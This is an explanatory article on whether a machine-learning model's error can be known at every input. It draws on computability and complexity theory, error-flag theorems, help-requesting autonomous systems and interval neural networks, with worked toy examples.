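# Can a Learned Model's Error Be Known at Every Input? Limits from Computability and Complexity Theory

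## What does it mean to know a model's error at every input?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rule nobody wrote by hand. Its developers collect examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs come close to the right ones. The developers then run the trained model on further examples, called the test set, and report its average error. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays agrees with radiologists on 95 of 100 test scans. That figure summarizes the model's performance on those 100 scans, but it doesn't show whether the model will be right about the next patient's scan, which no radiologist has looked at yet.

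Two branches of theoretical computer science bear on whether anyone can calculate the error on such an untried input, or at least put an upper bound on it. Computability theory studies which problems a computer can solve, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the solvable ones take. Applying either one requires an exact definition of "error".

### Target, model and error

The *target function*, f, is the correct input-output rule. The *model*, f̂, is the learned function whose error we want to know, and the *domain* is the set of all inputs the model could receive. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) describes learning as a process in which a training algorithm receives pairs (x, f(x)) and returns a function f̂ that should be close to f.

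An example small enough for pencil and paper has the real numbers from 0 to 1 as its domain. The target is f(x) = x(1 − x), a low arch that rises from 0 to a height of 0.25 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0. The model is

f̂(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5).

This is a very small neural network. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (weights), adds constants, and usually applies a simple function to the results. Here that function is max(0, t), called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A *ReLU network* is built only from linear maps and ReLU. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the formal definition.

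Below x = 0.5, the term with the 2 in front is zero, so f̂(x) = x. Above 0.5, f̂(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The graph is a tent, two straight lines that meet at a height of 0.5. The tent and the arch touch at 0 and 1 and nowhere in between.

The *pointwise error* is the distance between f̂(x) and f(x) at one input x. On the left half of the domain, the error is x − x(1 − x) = x², and on the right half it is (1 − x)². So the model is off by 0.01 at x = 0.1, by 0.09 at x = 0.3 and by 0.25 at x = 0.5.

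The *worst-case error*, often called "uniform" or "sup-norm" error in research papers, is the largest pointwise error over the domain. For the tent it is 0.25, at x = 0.5, where the model's output is twice the correct value.

The *average error* is the expected pointwise error when inputs come from a stated probability distribution. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average is the area under the error curve, 2·∫x² dx from 0 to 0.5. This equals 1/12 (about 0.083), a third of the worst-case error.

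The average error depends on the probability distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the average error falls to about 0.003. If they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, it rises to about 0.203, some sixty times as much, with the same model and target. The worst-case error depends on the domain but not on a distribution. Boche and colleagues similarly distinguish global from local guarantees, because an estimate of the size of the set of failures describes the whole domain and gives no assurance about a particular input.

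"Knowing the error at every input" can therefore mean several things of different strength. The strongest is having a procedure that takes any x and returns the pointwise error there. For the tent, this error is the square of the distance from x to the nearer end of the interval. A single upper bound on the error over the whole domain is weaker. For the tent, 0.25 is such a bound, and so is 0.3, though it is slightly less useful. Another weaker version is an *error flag*, a program that outputs "yes" or "no" at each input according to whether the model's answer is within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.04, a correct flag for the tent would output "yes" below 0.2 and above 0.8.

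### Where the right answers come from

The error at an input x is the distance between the target value f(x) and the model's output f̂(x), and the model gives only the second. What we can learn about the error depends on whether we have samples of f, the weights of f̂, a formal description of f, or some combination of these.

With the weights alone, one can run the tent on any input and find the kink at 0.5, but one can't determine its error, which also depends on the target. If the target were "the distance from x to the nearer end of the interval", the same weights would give an error of zero everywhere. The weights also don't usually reveal which function a network computes. Bollig shows two networks of identical shape. One has weights of 1, −1 and 0 and returns the larger of two numbers exactly. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it comes close to the larger number for the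 inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), returning 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. But working through its weights for the input (−100, −100) gives 0.07, where the larger number is −100.

A sample is a pair of an input and its correct output. Three samples of the arch, at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, determine that the tent's error at those inputs is 0, 0.25 and 0, but they don't determine its error at x = 0.25. Adding 64·x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) to the arch gives another target with the same three samples, but the tent's error at 0.25 is now about 2.94 instead of 0.0625. Replacing 64 with a larger number can make this error as large as we like. To rule out such targets, we have to assume something about f beforehand, for instance that it is never very steep.

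A formal description of f, such as x(1 − x), is a formula, program or logical condition that determines the right answer for every input. Together, this description and the model's weights define the error mathematically, so a verification program can search for the worst input without running any tests. A *specification* is a formal statement of what the model's output must satisfy on a stated set of inputs. For example, the tent meets the specification "for every x between 0 and 1, the output lies within 0.25 of x(1 − x)."

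For pictures and language there is no such formula. Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. The right answers usually come from people, who label the pictures or rate the replies. So f is known only through a finite list of samples, each of which takes somebody time to produce. If two careful people disagree about a blurred photograph, f may have no value there, and then the model's error there is undefined.

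Some useful properties can be stated without having f. Bollig lists several, including robustness (small changes to a picture don't change its label), fairness (a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's sensitive features change) and the equivalence of a large network with a smaller replacement. All of these compare a model's outputs with other outputs rather than with f, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust even though it mislabels every picture of anything else.

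### What an algorithm can settle

Proving that no algorithm exists for a task requires a definition of "algorithm". The standard one comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936). A *Turing machine* has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or carries one symbol. At every step, the machine's state and the contents of the current square determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape, and which state it enters next. Turing also constructed a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and carries out the same computation.

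Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The thesis has no proof, since it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that this makes negative results very strong, because if no Turing machine computes a function, then no computer that anyone could build will compute it. Positive results are weak, because a computable function may still require more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

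The best-known task without an algorithm is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the short proof roughly as follows.

1. Suppose some program H always gives the correct answer.
2. Build a new program q that takes the text of a program p as its input. It uses H to find out whether p halts when p receives its own text.
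3. If H's answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. If q halts there, H's answer was yes, so q went into the endless loop. If q does not halt there, H's answer was no, so q stopped.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Textbooks generally credit Turing with this argument, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the argument nor the halting problem in his 1936 paper, since Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene printed the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove that no algorithm can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. This is much the same result, and Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give him qualified credit.

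A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. It is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm stops and outputs "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops, is semi-decidable because one can run the program and output "yes" if it stops. If another algorithm could confirm every "no", one could decide the problem by running both side by side. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

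The tent illustrates a one-sided search. To find out whether its error exceeds 0.2 at some fraction between 0 and 1, a search can test 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. It stops immediately, because the error at 1/2 is 0.25. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the search never stops, and however many fractions it has tested, it cannot rule out a larger error at one it hasn't. Algebra can rule this out, because x² is at most 0.25 on the left half of the domain and (1 − x)² is at most 0.25 on the right. So the fact that this search runs forever does not show that the problem is undecidable, which would mean that no algorithm could solve it.

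A proof of undecidability also has to concern an infinite family of questions, such as one for every program, every network of some kind, or every input to one network. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether the tent's worst-case error is below 0.3, is always decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which.

Most such proofs today proceed by *reduction*. Reducing problem A to problem B means giving a procedure that translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. An algorithm for B would then yield one for A, so if A is undecidable, B is too. For example, the halting problem reduces to Turing's printing problem. Any program can be altered to print a star when it halts and at no other time, so an algorithm that decides which programs print a star could also be used to decide which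 programs halt.

### Algorithms on real numbers

Programs are finite texts, but the tent's inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A machine can't read infinitely many digits, so it has to work from approximations, and these must be chosen carefully.

Turing originally represented a computable real number by its digits. Hamkins and Nenu illustrate the problem with this by adding 0.222… and 0.777…. If the pattern continues forever, the sum is 0.999…, but a larger digit far along in either number would cause a carry that runs to the front and changes the answer to 1.000…. An adding program that has read a million digits of each number still cannot safely print the first digit of the sum. The modern definition avoids this problem by calling a real number computable if some algorithm produces a sequence of fractions whose nth member lies within 1/2ⁿ of it. Addition then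 works, because good approximations to two numbers add up to a good approximation to their sum.

A *computable real function* is one whose value an algorithm can approximate to any requested precision, given good enough approximations of the input. The tent, the arch and the error between them are computable in this sense. The error curve is nowhere steeper than 1, so knowing x to within 1/2ⁿ is enough to know the error to within 1/2ⁿ.

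Functions that jump, however, are not computable in this sense. Consider the rule "output 1 if x is at least 0.5, otherwise 0", and suppose every approximation to x reads 0.5. However many approximations a program has read, the true input may still be slightly below 0.5, so the program can never safely choose either output. This example illustrates a general theorem that every computable real function is continuous. The theorem creates difficulties for classifiers, which jump from one label to another.

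### Time and memory

Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how the number of simple operations needed to solve them grows with the length n of the question (Mole, 2025, *Computational Complexity*). A problem is usually considered feasible if it belongs to the class P, which means that the number of steps is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Three larger classes matter for neural networks.

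- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with an exponential amount of memory, on the order of 2 to some fixed power of n.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it by a quick translation, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, though most researchers believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says this conjecture is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Researchers have proved that EXPSPACE is larger than PSPACE.

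NP is a fairly natural fit for questions about error, because a single input can prove that the error exceeds a threshold. For example, anyone can confirm that the tent's error exceeds 0.2 somewhere by checking the input 0.5. No single input can prove that the error never exceeds 0.3.

### Three obstacles

People who say a model's error "cannot be known" may mean that information is missing, that no algorithm exists, or that the algorithm takes too long. These obstacles have different remedies, and proving that one exists usually doesn't show whether the others do.

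The three samples of the arch did not give enough information to determine the error at x = 0.25. An infinitely fast computer would not help with this, but one more sample, or a justified assumption about how steep f can be, would help.

For some functions, no algorithm can compute a model's error at every input. Let the inputs be computer programs, and let f(p) be 1 if p halts on its own text and 0 if it does not, so that every input has exactly one right answer. Now take any model whose outputs are 0 or 1. A program that computed the model's error at every p could also compute f(p), which equals the model's output where the error is 0 and the opposite value where the error is 1. It would therefore decide which programs halt on their own text, which the proof above shows is impossible. Faster hardware does not remove this limit, and extra samples help only for the programs sampled.

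When the algorithm merely takes too long, better hardware or a cleverer method does help, at least up to a point.

Boche and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of earlier work, separating an explosion in the number of samples that learning requires from algorithmic failure. They divide algorithmic failure into cases where no algorithm computes the target and cases where one does, but no learning algorithm can find it from data.

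On a finite domain with known answers, two of the three obstacles vanish. If we round the tent's inputs to one decimal place, only eleven remain: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Replacing real numbers by a discrete set of values is called *quantisation*, and all digital hardware does it, far more finely. We can then run the model on each input and take the difference between its output and the right answer. The errors are 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, then the same values back down to 0. Their average is 0.85/11, or about 0.077, and the largest is 0.25. No information is missing, because we have every right answer, and an algorithm exists, because the loop ends after eleven rounds. The same loop works for any finite domain, provided that the model always produces an output and the right answers are available. Answers can exist without being available. For example, there are only finitely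 many programs of up to a hundred characters, so a correct table of which ones halt must exist, but nobody has it, so information is again missing.

The remaining question is how long it takes to check every input. Eleven inputs take almost no time. A model whose only input is one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which an ordinary computer can get through. But if the input is a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

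## Can a program tell, for each input, whether the model's answer is right?

Nobody can check a model's answers on all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ small greyscale pictures in advance, but users rarely need that. A doctor looking at one X-ray wants to know whether the model is right about that X-ray, and an error flag running alongside the model would be enough. Boche and colleagues studied whether such flags can exist and mostly concluded that they can't. Their paper appeared as a preprint in August 2024 and in a journal in 2025. The main theorems are the same in both, but the conclusions are more cautious in the journal version.

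### Targets that no program can compute

Boche and colleagues say that a problem suffers from *Type 1 failure* if no program solves it. Whatever program one writes, there is then some input at which nothing guarantees a correct output. The fault lies in the target function f and not in the model, so more data or a different network can't repair it. (Type 2 failure is their name for the case where such a program exists but can't be learned from data.)

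Their main example is classifying inputs made of computable real numbers. The function f gives each input one label from a fixed list. A program reads an input x as a sequence of approximations, the kth of which is within 1/2ᵏ of x.

Suppose a program computes f and is given approximations to x that are twice as accurate as they have to be. It prints a label after reading some number of them, say twenty. Those twenty approximations are also accurate enough for any input y within 1/2²¹ (about half a millionth) of x, so the program would print the same label for y. Every input therefore has a small neighbourhood of inputs that share its label, which is why computable functions are continuous. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and independently Tseitin, proved that functions are still continuous at every computable input when the program computing them is given the text of an algorithm that generates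 x.

If the domain is a single interval, the program must print the same label at every input. Suppose it printed 1 at 0.2 and 2 at 0.8. We can run it at the midpoint, 0.5, keep a half whose two ends have different labels, and repeat the process on that half. The intervals shrink to some number c, which is computable because the halving is a mechanical procedure, so c is a valid input. The program prints some label at c, and the same label at every input close enough to c. But after enough halvings, both ends of the interval are that close to c and still have different labels, so no such program exists.

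The halving argument rules out some classifiers that continuity alone does not. Let a be a number that no algorithm can approximate, and let the label f(x) be 1 for x below a and 2 for x above it. The only jump is at a, which no program could receive as an input, so f is continuous at every computable input. But a program for f would let us compute a by halving, so no such program exists.

The argument also works along a line between any two inputs in a larger domain. If the brightness of each pixel can be any real number from 0 to 255, we can gradually blend a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, and the label has to change at some point. So a classifier on a connected domain (roughly, one that is all in one piece) is computable only if it gives every input the same label.

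Boche and colleagues point out that the problem in a neural-network classifier arises in the last step. The network computes continuous quantities, such as a score for each label. A final rule then turns them into a label, for example by picking the highest score, and the rule's output jumps where two scores tie for highest.

Classification is easier when the domain has gaps between the classes. If class 1 is the interval from 0 to 1, class 2 is the interval from 2 to 3, and nothing else can occur, a program only has to compare an approximation of x with 1.5. In general, Boche and colleagues show that a classifier is computable exactly when each of its classes is semi-decidable. A program can then run a search for each class in parallel and output the label of the class whose search stops. But developers often want an extra label for "none of these", to catch distorted inputs or things absent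 from the training data. Adding this label fills the gaps, so the domain becomes connected and the classifier uncomputable.

Proposition 3.5, in both versions of the paper, is too strong. It states that f is not computable if the distance between two classes is zero. Let the domain be all numbers between 0 and 2 except 1, with label 1 below 1 and label 2 above it. The two classes come arbitrarily close, so their distance is zero. Yet a program can compute the label by reading approximations of x until they show which side of 1 it is on. The program stops at every input because x is never 1, although the number of approximations it needs has no upper limit. An input of 1.001 takes about ten, and 1.000001 takes about twenty. A classifier does become uncomputable if some input in the domain lies exactly on a border. The theorems on error flags still hold, because they concern connected domains,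 where the halving argument is enough.

*A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, by Crook, Morgan and colleagues, avoids the difficulty by letting a classifier give no answer. For example, a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight line or a flat surface, gives a different label on each side and runs forever on points exactly on the boundary. With this definition, several useful checks are computable. One of them takes an input x and a distance r, and returns 1 if every input within r of x gets the same label, and 0 if some input closer than r gets a different label from x. Otherwise it gives no answer, which can happen because some input within r has no label or because a different label appears only at a distance of exactly r.

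Crook and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could run this check to decide whether to trust its classifier on the current sensor data, although they don't intend their own procedures to be implemented. Like other robustness checks, this one compares the classifier's outputs only with each other, but an error flag has to compare the model with f.

### The flag theorems

Let f be any real-valued target, f̂ a computable model and ε the tolerance. An input x is good if |f(x) − f̂(x)| < ε. Proposition 4.1 of Boche and colleagues has two parts.

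- A flag that stops at every input, printing 1 at the good ones and 0 at the others, exists if and only if the set of good inputs is decidable.
- A one-sided flag, which prints 1 at the good inputs but may run forever at the others, exists if and only if the set of good inputs is semi-decidable.

A flag that only has to report failures exists under the matching condition on the set of bad inputs.

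A flag that always stops is itself a classifier with two labels, so on a connected domain it must give the same output everywhere. It follows that, on such a domain, a model whose good inputs form a decidable set exists if and only if some computable function approximates f with a worst-case error below ε (Corollary 4.3). A flag that always stops and is always right is therefore possible there only if some model is accurate enough on every input to make a flag unnecessary.

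The corollary must also assume that the model is good at one or more inputs, as any model worth flagging would be. Without this assumption it fails, because a model that is wrong everywhere also has a correct flag. For example, if f only takes values between −1 and 1, a model that always outputs 100 is never within 0.5 of f, so a flag that always prints 0 is correct.

A classifier's labels are whole numbers, so any output within a tolerance below 1/2 can be rounded to the exact label. Hence, if f has more than one label and a connected domain, and the model is right on at least one input, no flag at such a tolerance is correct on every input.

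### Imitating a jump

Boche and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two flags with the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. It jumps at 0, so no program computes it. The model is

f̂(x) = (2/π)·arctan(x),

a smooth S-shaped curve that climbs from nearly −1 on the far left to nearly 1 on the far right.

For positive x the error is 1 − (2/π)·arctan(x), which shrinks as x grows. It falls below ε once x exceeds

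x₀ = tan(π(1 − ε)/2).

The threshold x₀ is 1 for a tolerance of 0.5, about 6.3 for 0.1, and about 64 for 0.01. By symmetry, the good inputs are those above x₀ and those below −x₀. A one-sided flag is therefore easy to write. The program reads approximations to x until they show that x is above x₀ or below −x₀, then prints 1.

This works if the sign function is 1 or −1 at 0. Many textbooks set it to 0 there, which makes the model exactly right at 0 and adds an isolated point to the good inputs. No finite number of approximations can confirm that x is exactly 0, so even the one-sided flag fails under that convention.

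Using a steeper curve, arctan(1000x) instead of arctan(x), makes the bad region 1,000 times smaller, so with a tolerance of 0.1 it ends at about 0.0063. But no continuous curve removes the region. To keep its worst-case error to 0.9, for example, a model would have to output at most −0.1 just to the left of 0 and at least 0.1 just to the right, so it would have to jump too.

The appendix to the paper describes a looser kind of decidability that suits this case. A program has to stop at every input, but it may give wrong answers on a set of total size less than 1/2ⁿ, for any n chosen beforehand. For the sign function, the program can read x to sufficient precision and print the sign of the approximation, which can be wrong only when x is very close to 0. Such errors are rare if the inputs are spread out evenly, but an input near 0 may still get the wrong sign.

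A program can also compute the two-sided flag for the arctan model at all but two inputs. It prints 1 once it has established that x lies outside the interval from −x₀ to x₀, and 0 once it has established that x lies strictly inside. At the two remaining inputs, x₀ and −x₀, it runs forever.

### A test that always stops

The flag can also be uncomputable when f is computable. At a tolerance of 0.04, the correct flag for the tent changes value at 0.2 and 0.8. The tent's domain is connected, so no program computes this flag. Boche and colleagues remark in passing that one can construct the flag for any ε whenever f is computable. This is true if one may also choose a new model, since one could choose f itself, which has no error. It isn't true of the tent.

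The only troublesome inputs are 0.2 and 0.8, where the error is exactly 0.04. A program that reads approximations to 0.2 can calculate the error to any number of digits, getting 0.0400..., and still can't rule out that the true value is slightly smaller. The logician H. Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can determine whether two computable real numbers are equal, although an algorithm can always find the larger of two unequal ones.

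The error itself is computable whenever f and f̂ both are. To find it to within δ, approximate each of the two outputs to within δ/2 and subtract. So the error at every input is known to whatever precision one likes, and only the exact yes-or-no question can go unanswered. A slightly more tolerant question avoids even that:

1. Compute a fraction q that differs from the error by less than ε/2.
2. If q is below 1.5ε, print "the error is below 2ε".
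3. Otherwise, print "the error is above ε".

This program always stops and never prints anything false. If q is below 1.5ε, the error is below 1.5ε + 0.5ε = 2ε, and if q is 1.5ε or more, the error is above 1.5ε − 0.5ε = ε. For the tent with ε = 0.04, the program always prints "below 0.08" at input 0.2. At 0.25 the error is 0.0625, so q could fall on either side of 0.06 and the program could print either answer, both of which are true.

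The continuity theorem does not rule out this test because the test's output depends on how x is approximated, not on x alone. Two people who enter different approximations to 0.25 may get different answers. Computing the error more accurately can narrow the gap, for instance from 2ε to 1.01ε. For a tolerance of 0.04, the upper limit would then be 0.0404, a difference few engineers would object to. In one of their proofs, Boche and colleagues similarly compute the difference between two networks to a precision of ε/2 and accept if the result is below ε/2.

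If f is computable and we have a program for it, the impossibility of an exact flag is mostly a technicality. For example, someone who trains a fast model to imitate a slow but trusted physics simulation can check any output by running the simulation, but then they lose the speed they wanted from the model.

The tolerant test can also work for some uncomputable f. With the sign function and the arctan model, the error is below 0.2 if x is more than 3.1 away from 0, and above 0.1 if x is less than 6.3 away. Every x satisfies at least one of these conditions, so a program can read approximations of x until it confirms one of the conditions.

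For some other targets, even a tolerant test is impossible. Number the programs that need no input 0, 1, 2 and so on. For x ≥ 0, let f(x) be 0 except for a narrow triangular bump of height 1 centred at n + 1/4 for each program n that eventually halts. This f has no jumps. A model that outputs 0 everywhere has an error of 1 at n + 1/4 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. A tolerant test that printed either "below 0.5" or "above 0.25" would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. A one-sided flag can still report the errors at these points by running program n and printing "wrong" if it halts, but there is no limit on how long that could take. No program can confirm all the points at which the model is right.

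On a bounded interval, f is computable. Between 0 and 1,000, for example, there are only a thousand possible bumps, and some program contains the correct list of them. More generally, any continuous target on a closed, bounded interval has a computable approximation within any given ε, because a theorem of Weierstrass implies that some polynomial with rational coefficients stays that close to the target throughout the interval. Finding that polynomial may require facts about the target that nobody knows.

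### Systems that ask for help

Boche and colleagues apply their theorems to machines that ask a person for help. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel had each asked whether an autonomous system can recognise the tasks it can't solve and request help instead of making a mistake. In the preprint, Boche and colleagues conclude that no digital hardware can implement the algorithms that Kahneman and Abbeel envisioned. If f is uncomputable, any algorithm for it gives wrong answers at some inputs, and no algorithm recognises all of these failures.

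The journal version makes milder claims. Boche and colleagues call the theorems evidence of limitations in certain scenarios. They give the example of a self-driving car that can ask a human for help, and say nobody can guarantee that it will ask when computability limits its performance. They add that it is unclear how much non-computability matters in practice, and they caution against concluding that autonomous systems are generally prone to failure. But they do think the results show that strict technical and legal demands for trustworthiness are impossible to meet, and that weaker measures such as statistical testing must suffice.

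Even the milder claim about the car is too broad because it doesn't separate two mistakes a flag can make. The flag can mark a wrong answer as right, or it can request help when the answer is right. The theorems rule out a flag that always halts and never makes either mistake, but they don't rule out one that makes only the second. For example, a car that always requests help never misses a failure, though it is useless.

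A program can do far better than that for the sign function. Suppose it reads x to within 0.05 and flags x as needing help whenever this approximation is less than 6.4 away from 0. With the arctan model, it catches every error of 0.1 or more. It flags x needlessly only in two thin bands, one on each side of 0, at distances of roughly 6.31 to 6.45.

In the example with the bumps, suppose a checker always stops and marks the model's answer at n + 1/4 as right only if program n never halts. The checker must then needlessly request help for infinitely many programs that never halt. If there were only finitely many, one could add them to the checker as a list of exceptions and so solve the halting problem.

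How much the theorems matter for a self-driving car therefore depends on whether its hard cases are more like the sign function or the bumps. The border between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" seems closer to the sign function, and Boche and colleagues give no argument that driving involves anything like the halting problem. Computability theory doesn't rule out a car that brakes or hands over control somewhat too early near such a border, though such a car may be annoying.

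### Digital inputs

One objection is that computers don't receive real numbers as input. A digital camera, for example, outputs whole numbers, typically from 0 to 255. A program can test whole numbers for equality, so it can handle an input that lies exactly on a border.

Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded domain of whole numbers is computable (Proposition 4.12 in the preprint and 4.11 in the journal version). Such a domain is finite, so a program can store the right label for each input in a table. An error flag is computable too, because a program can store a "yes" or "no" for each input in the same way. Without the bound, Type 1 failure can occur even for whole numbers, which matters for models that read inputs of any length.

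The proof shows that a correct table exists but doesn't supply its entries. With eleven inputs and two labels, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible tables, and choosing the right one takes eleven correct answers, one for each input. For the small greyscale pictures, it would take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ correct answers.

If the original question was about continuous quantities, such as the distance to the car in front, somebody has to round them, and the rounded problem may have different answers from the original. Let f be an uncomputable function on the real numbers, and let f̂(x) be the value of f at the whole number nearest to x. In Proposition 4.13 of the preprint (4.12 in the journal version), Boche and colleagues state that for every sufficiently small ε, no program computes the flag that is 1 where f and f̂ differ by less than ε. They conclude that this rounding, or quantisation, is itself a non-computable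 task.

The proposition as stated has a counterexample. Let f be 0 up to and including 0.5, and 1 above that. This f isn't computable because it jumps at 0.5. But every number rounds to a whole number on its own side of the jump (the paper's formula rounds 0.5 down), so rounding never changes the value of f, and the correct flag prints 1 everywhere. The proposition holds if rounding changes f at some computable input, but then it also holds for computable targets. With f(x) = x and a tolerance of 0.1, the exact flag would have to switch its answer at 0.1, 0.9, 1.1 and so on, which no program can do. The tolerant test handles this case easily, since the error is the distance from x to the nearest whole number.

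Boche and colleagues also support their conclusion with a more general argument that a program able to verify that the quantised problem stays close to an uncomputable original could be used to compute the original. This concern applies to the bumps. At every whole number f is 0, so the rounded target is 0 everywhere and trivial to compute. Between n and n + 1/2, it agrees with the original exactly when program n never halts, which no program can determine for every n, however large the tolerance. A finer grid would include the points n + 1/4, but it would require the values of f at those points, which no program can compute.

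## Can a model be trained to give a correct error range at every input?

An error flag only outputs yes or no. A model could instead output a range, such as "between 14 and 17 degrees" for tomorrow's temperature. If the range at every input contains both the model's answer and the right answer, the pointwise error is never more than the width of the range.

### Two networks around the model

Oala, Heiß, Macdonald and colleagues proposed a way to train such ranges in *Interval Neural Networks* (2020). They start from a trained model and replace each weight with an interval that contains it. They then pass an input through the layers using interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each number could have. In effect, this adds two networks to the model, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, and the gap between their outputs is the stated uncertainty.

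The tent from earlier, f̂(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), can have such a range too. We can replace the weight on the first term, which is 1, with the interval from 0.5 to 1. At x = 0.8, the first term then lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Subtracting 0.6 for the second term gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2, which contains both the model's answer, 0.2, and the right answer, 0.16. Algebra shows that the arch x(1 − x) stays inside the range for every x from 0 to 1. But the range is often wider than necessary. At x = 1 it runs from −0.5 to 0, although the model's answer, 0, is exactly right.

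The algebra requires a formula for the target. Without one, the intervals have to be learned from training examples. For each example, the procedure squares the distance by which the right answer falls outside the interval, then adds the interval's width multiplied by a small number β. It looks for the intervals that minimize the total over all examples. A larger β gives narrower intervals.

The model's own answer lies inside the range at every input, because each weight lies inside its interval, but the right answer may lie outside it. For example, the second target from earlier, which matches the arch at all three samples, is about 3.19 at x = 0.25, where the tent's range is 0.125 to 0.25. Oala and colleagues warn that in older methods a low uncertainty score does not necessarily mean a small error. They claim that their ranges give more information about the error, including its direction,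 because the two bounds can lie at different distances from the model's answer.

### A minimiser that jumps

Training is a search for the weights that minimise some total, and a minimiser can be very sensitive to tiny changes in the data.

Oala and colleagues had medical imaging in mind, where a program has to reconstruct a picture from indirect measurements. A CT scanner, for example, measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through along many lines. If every measurement is a weighted sum of the pixels, recovering the picture is a *linear inverse problem*. There are often fewer measurements than pixels, which means many pictures fit the same scan.

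The smallest example has two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, and a scanner that measures only their sum. If the sum is 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit. To choose among them, a program could look for the cheapest fit:

minimise x₁ + (1 + δ)x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1, with neither pixel negative.

With x₁ = 1 − x₂, the quantity to minimize becomes 1 + δx₂. If δ is positive, x₂ should be as small as possible, so the answer is (1, 0). If δ is negative, the answer is (0, 1). If δ is 0, every picture that fits gives the same value, so any of them is an answer.

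Suppose a program reads δ from increasingly accurate approximations, and δ is 0. The program has to stop, say after reading δ to within a millionth, and output a picture. It could have read the same numbers if δ were half a millionth or minus half a millionth, and it would then have output the same picture. But the correct pictures in those two cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart, so the output is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them. If the program reads more digits, the same error occurs at smaller values of δ.

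The lowest cost is 1 when δ is positive and 1 + δ when δ is negative, so it varies continuously, and an error in δ changes it by at most the same amount. A program that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) comes within |δ|/2 of the lowest cost, but its picture may be completely wrong.

If δ is never exactly 0, a program can always find the right answer by reading until the sign of δ is clear, but there is no limit on how long this can take.

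### Training sets that look alike

The same jump occurs when we train ranges for the two-pixel scanner. Let the training set contain the pictures (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of which give a measurement of 1, and suppose that the model outputs (1, 0) there. With β = 0.01, the best range for the first pixel is 0.01 to 1. (It narrowly misses the 0 in the other picture because of the charge for width.)

If we brighten the second picture to (0, 1.000001), its measurement becomes 1.000001. The two measurements now differ, so a flexible enough network can fit both pictures exactly, and the best range for the first pixel at a measurement of 1 is the single point 1. A program that can't tell the two training sets apart has to output the same lower bound for both, so it is off by at least 0.495 in one case. However precisely the program reads the data, the second measurement could be too close to 1 for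 it to detect the difference.

A general theorem makes this precise for any linear inverse problem in which different pictures can give the same measurements. It assumes noiseless measurements, two or more training examples, and pictures scaled so that the squares of their pixel values add up to less than 1. The networks must be able to fit any training set whose measurements are all different, as ReLU networks with two or more layers can. For any κ below 1/8 and a small enough β (at most about 0.002 for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels), there are infinitely many collections of training sets for which good ranges exist, but no algorithm that reads the data inexactly can get within κ/2 of the best ranges on every training set in such a collection. The unavoidable error can thus be almost 1/16. Any randomised algorithm also fails on some training set at least half the time.

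The error can go in either direction:

- The range is too narrow if two measurements are really identical but rounding makes them look different. The computed uncertainty is then zero, even though two different pictures fit.
- The range is too wide if two measurements really differ but rounding makes them look identical.

Nobody can tell from the output which of these has happened. An attacker could also exploit the jump by making tiny changes to the training data.

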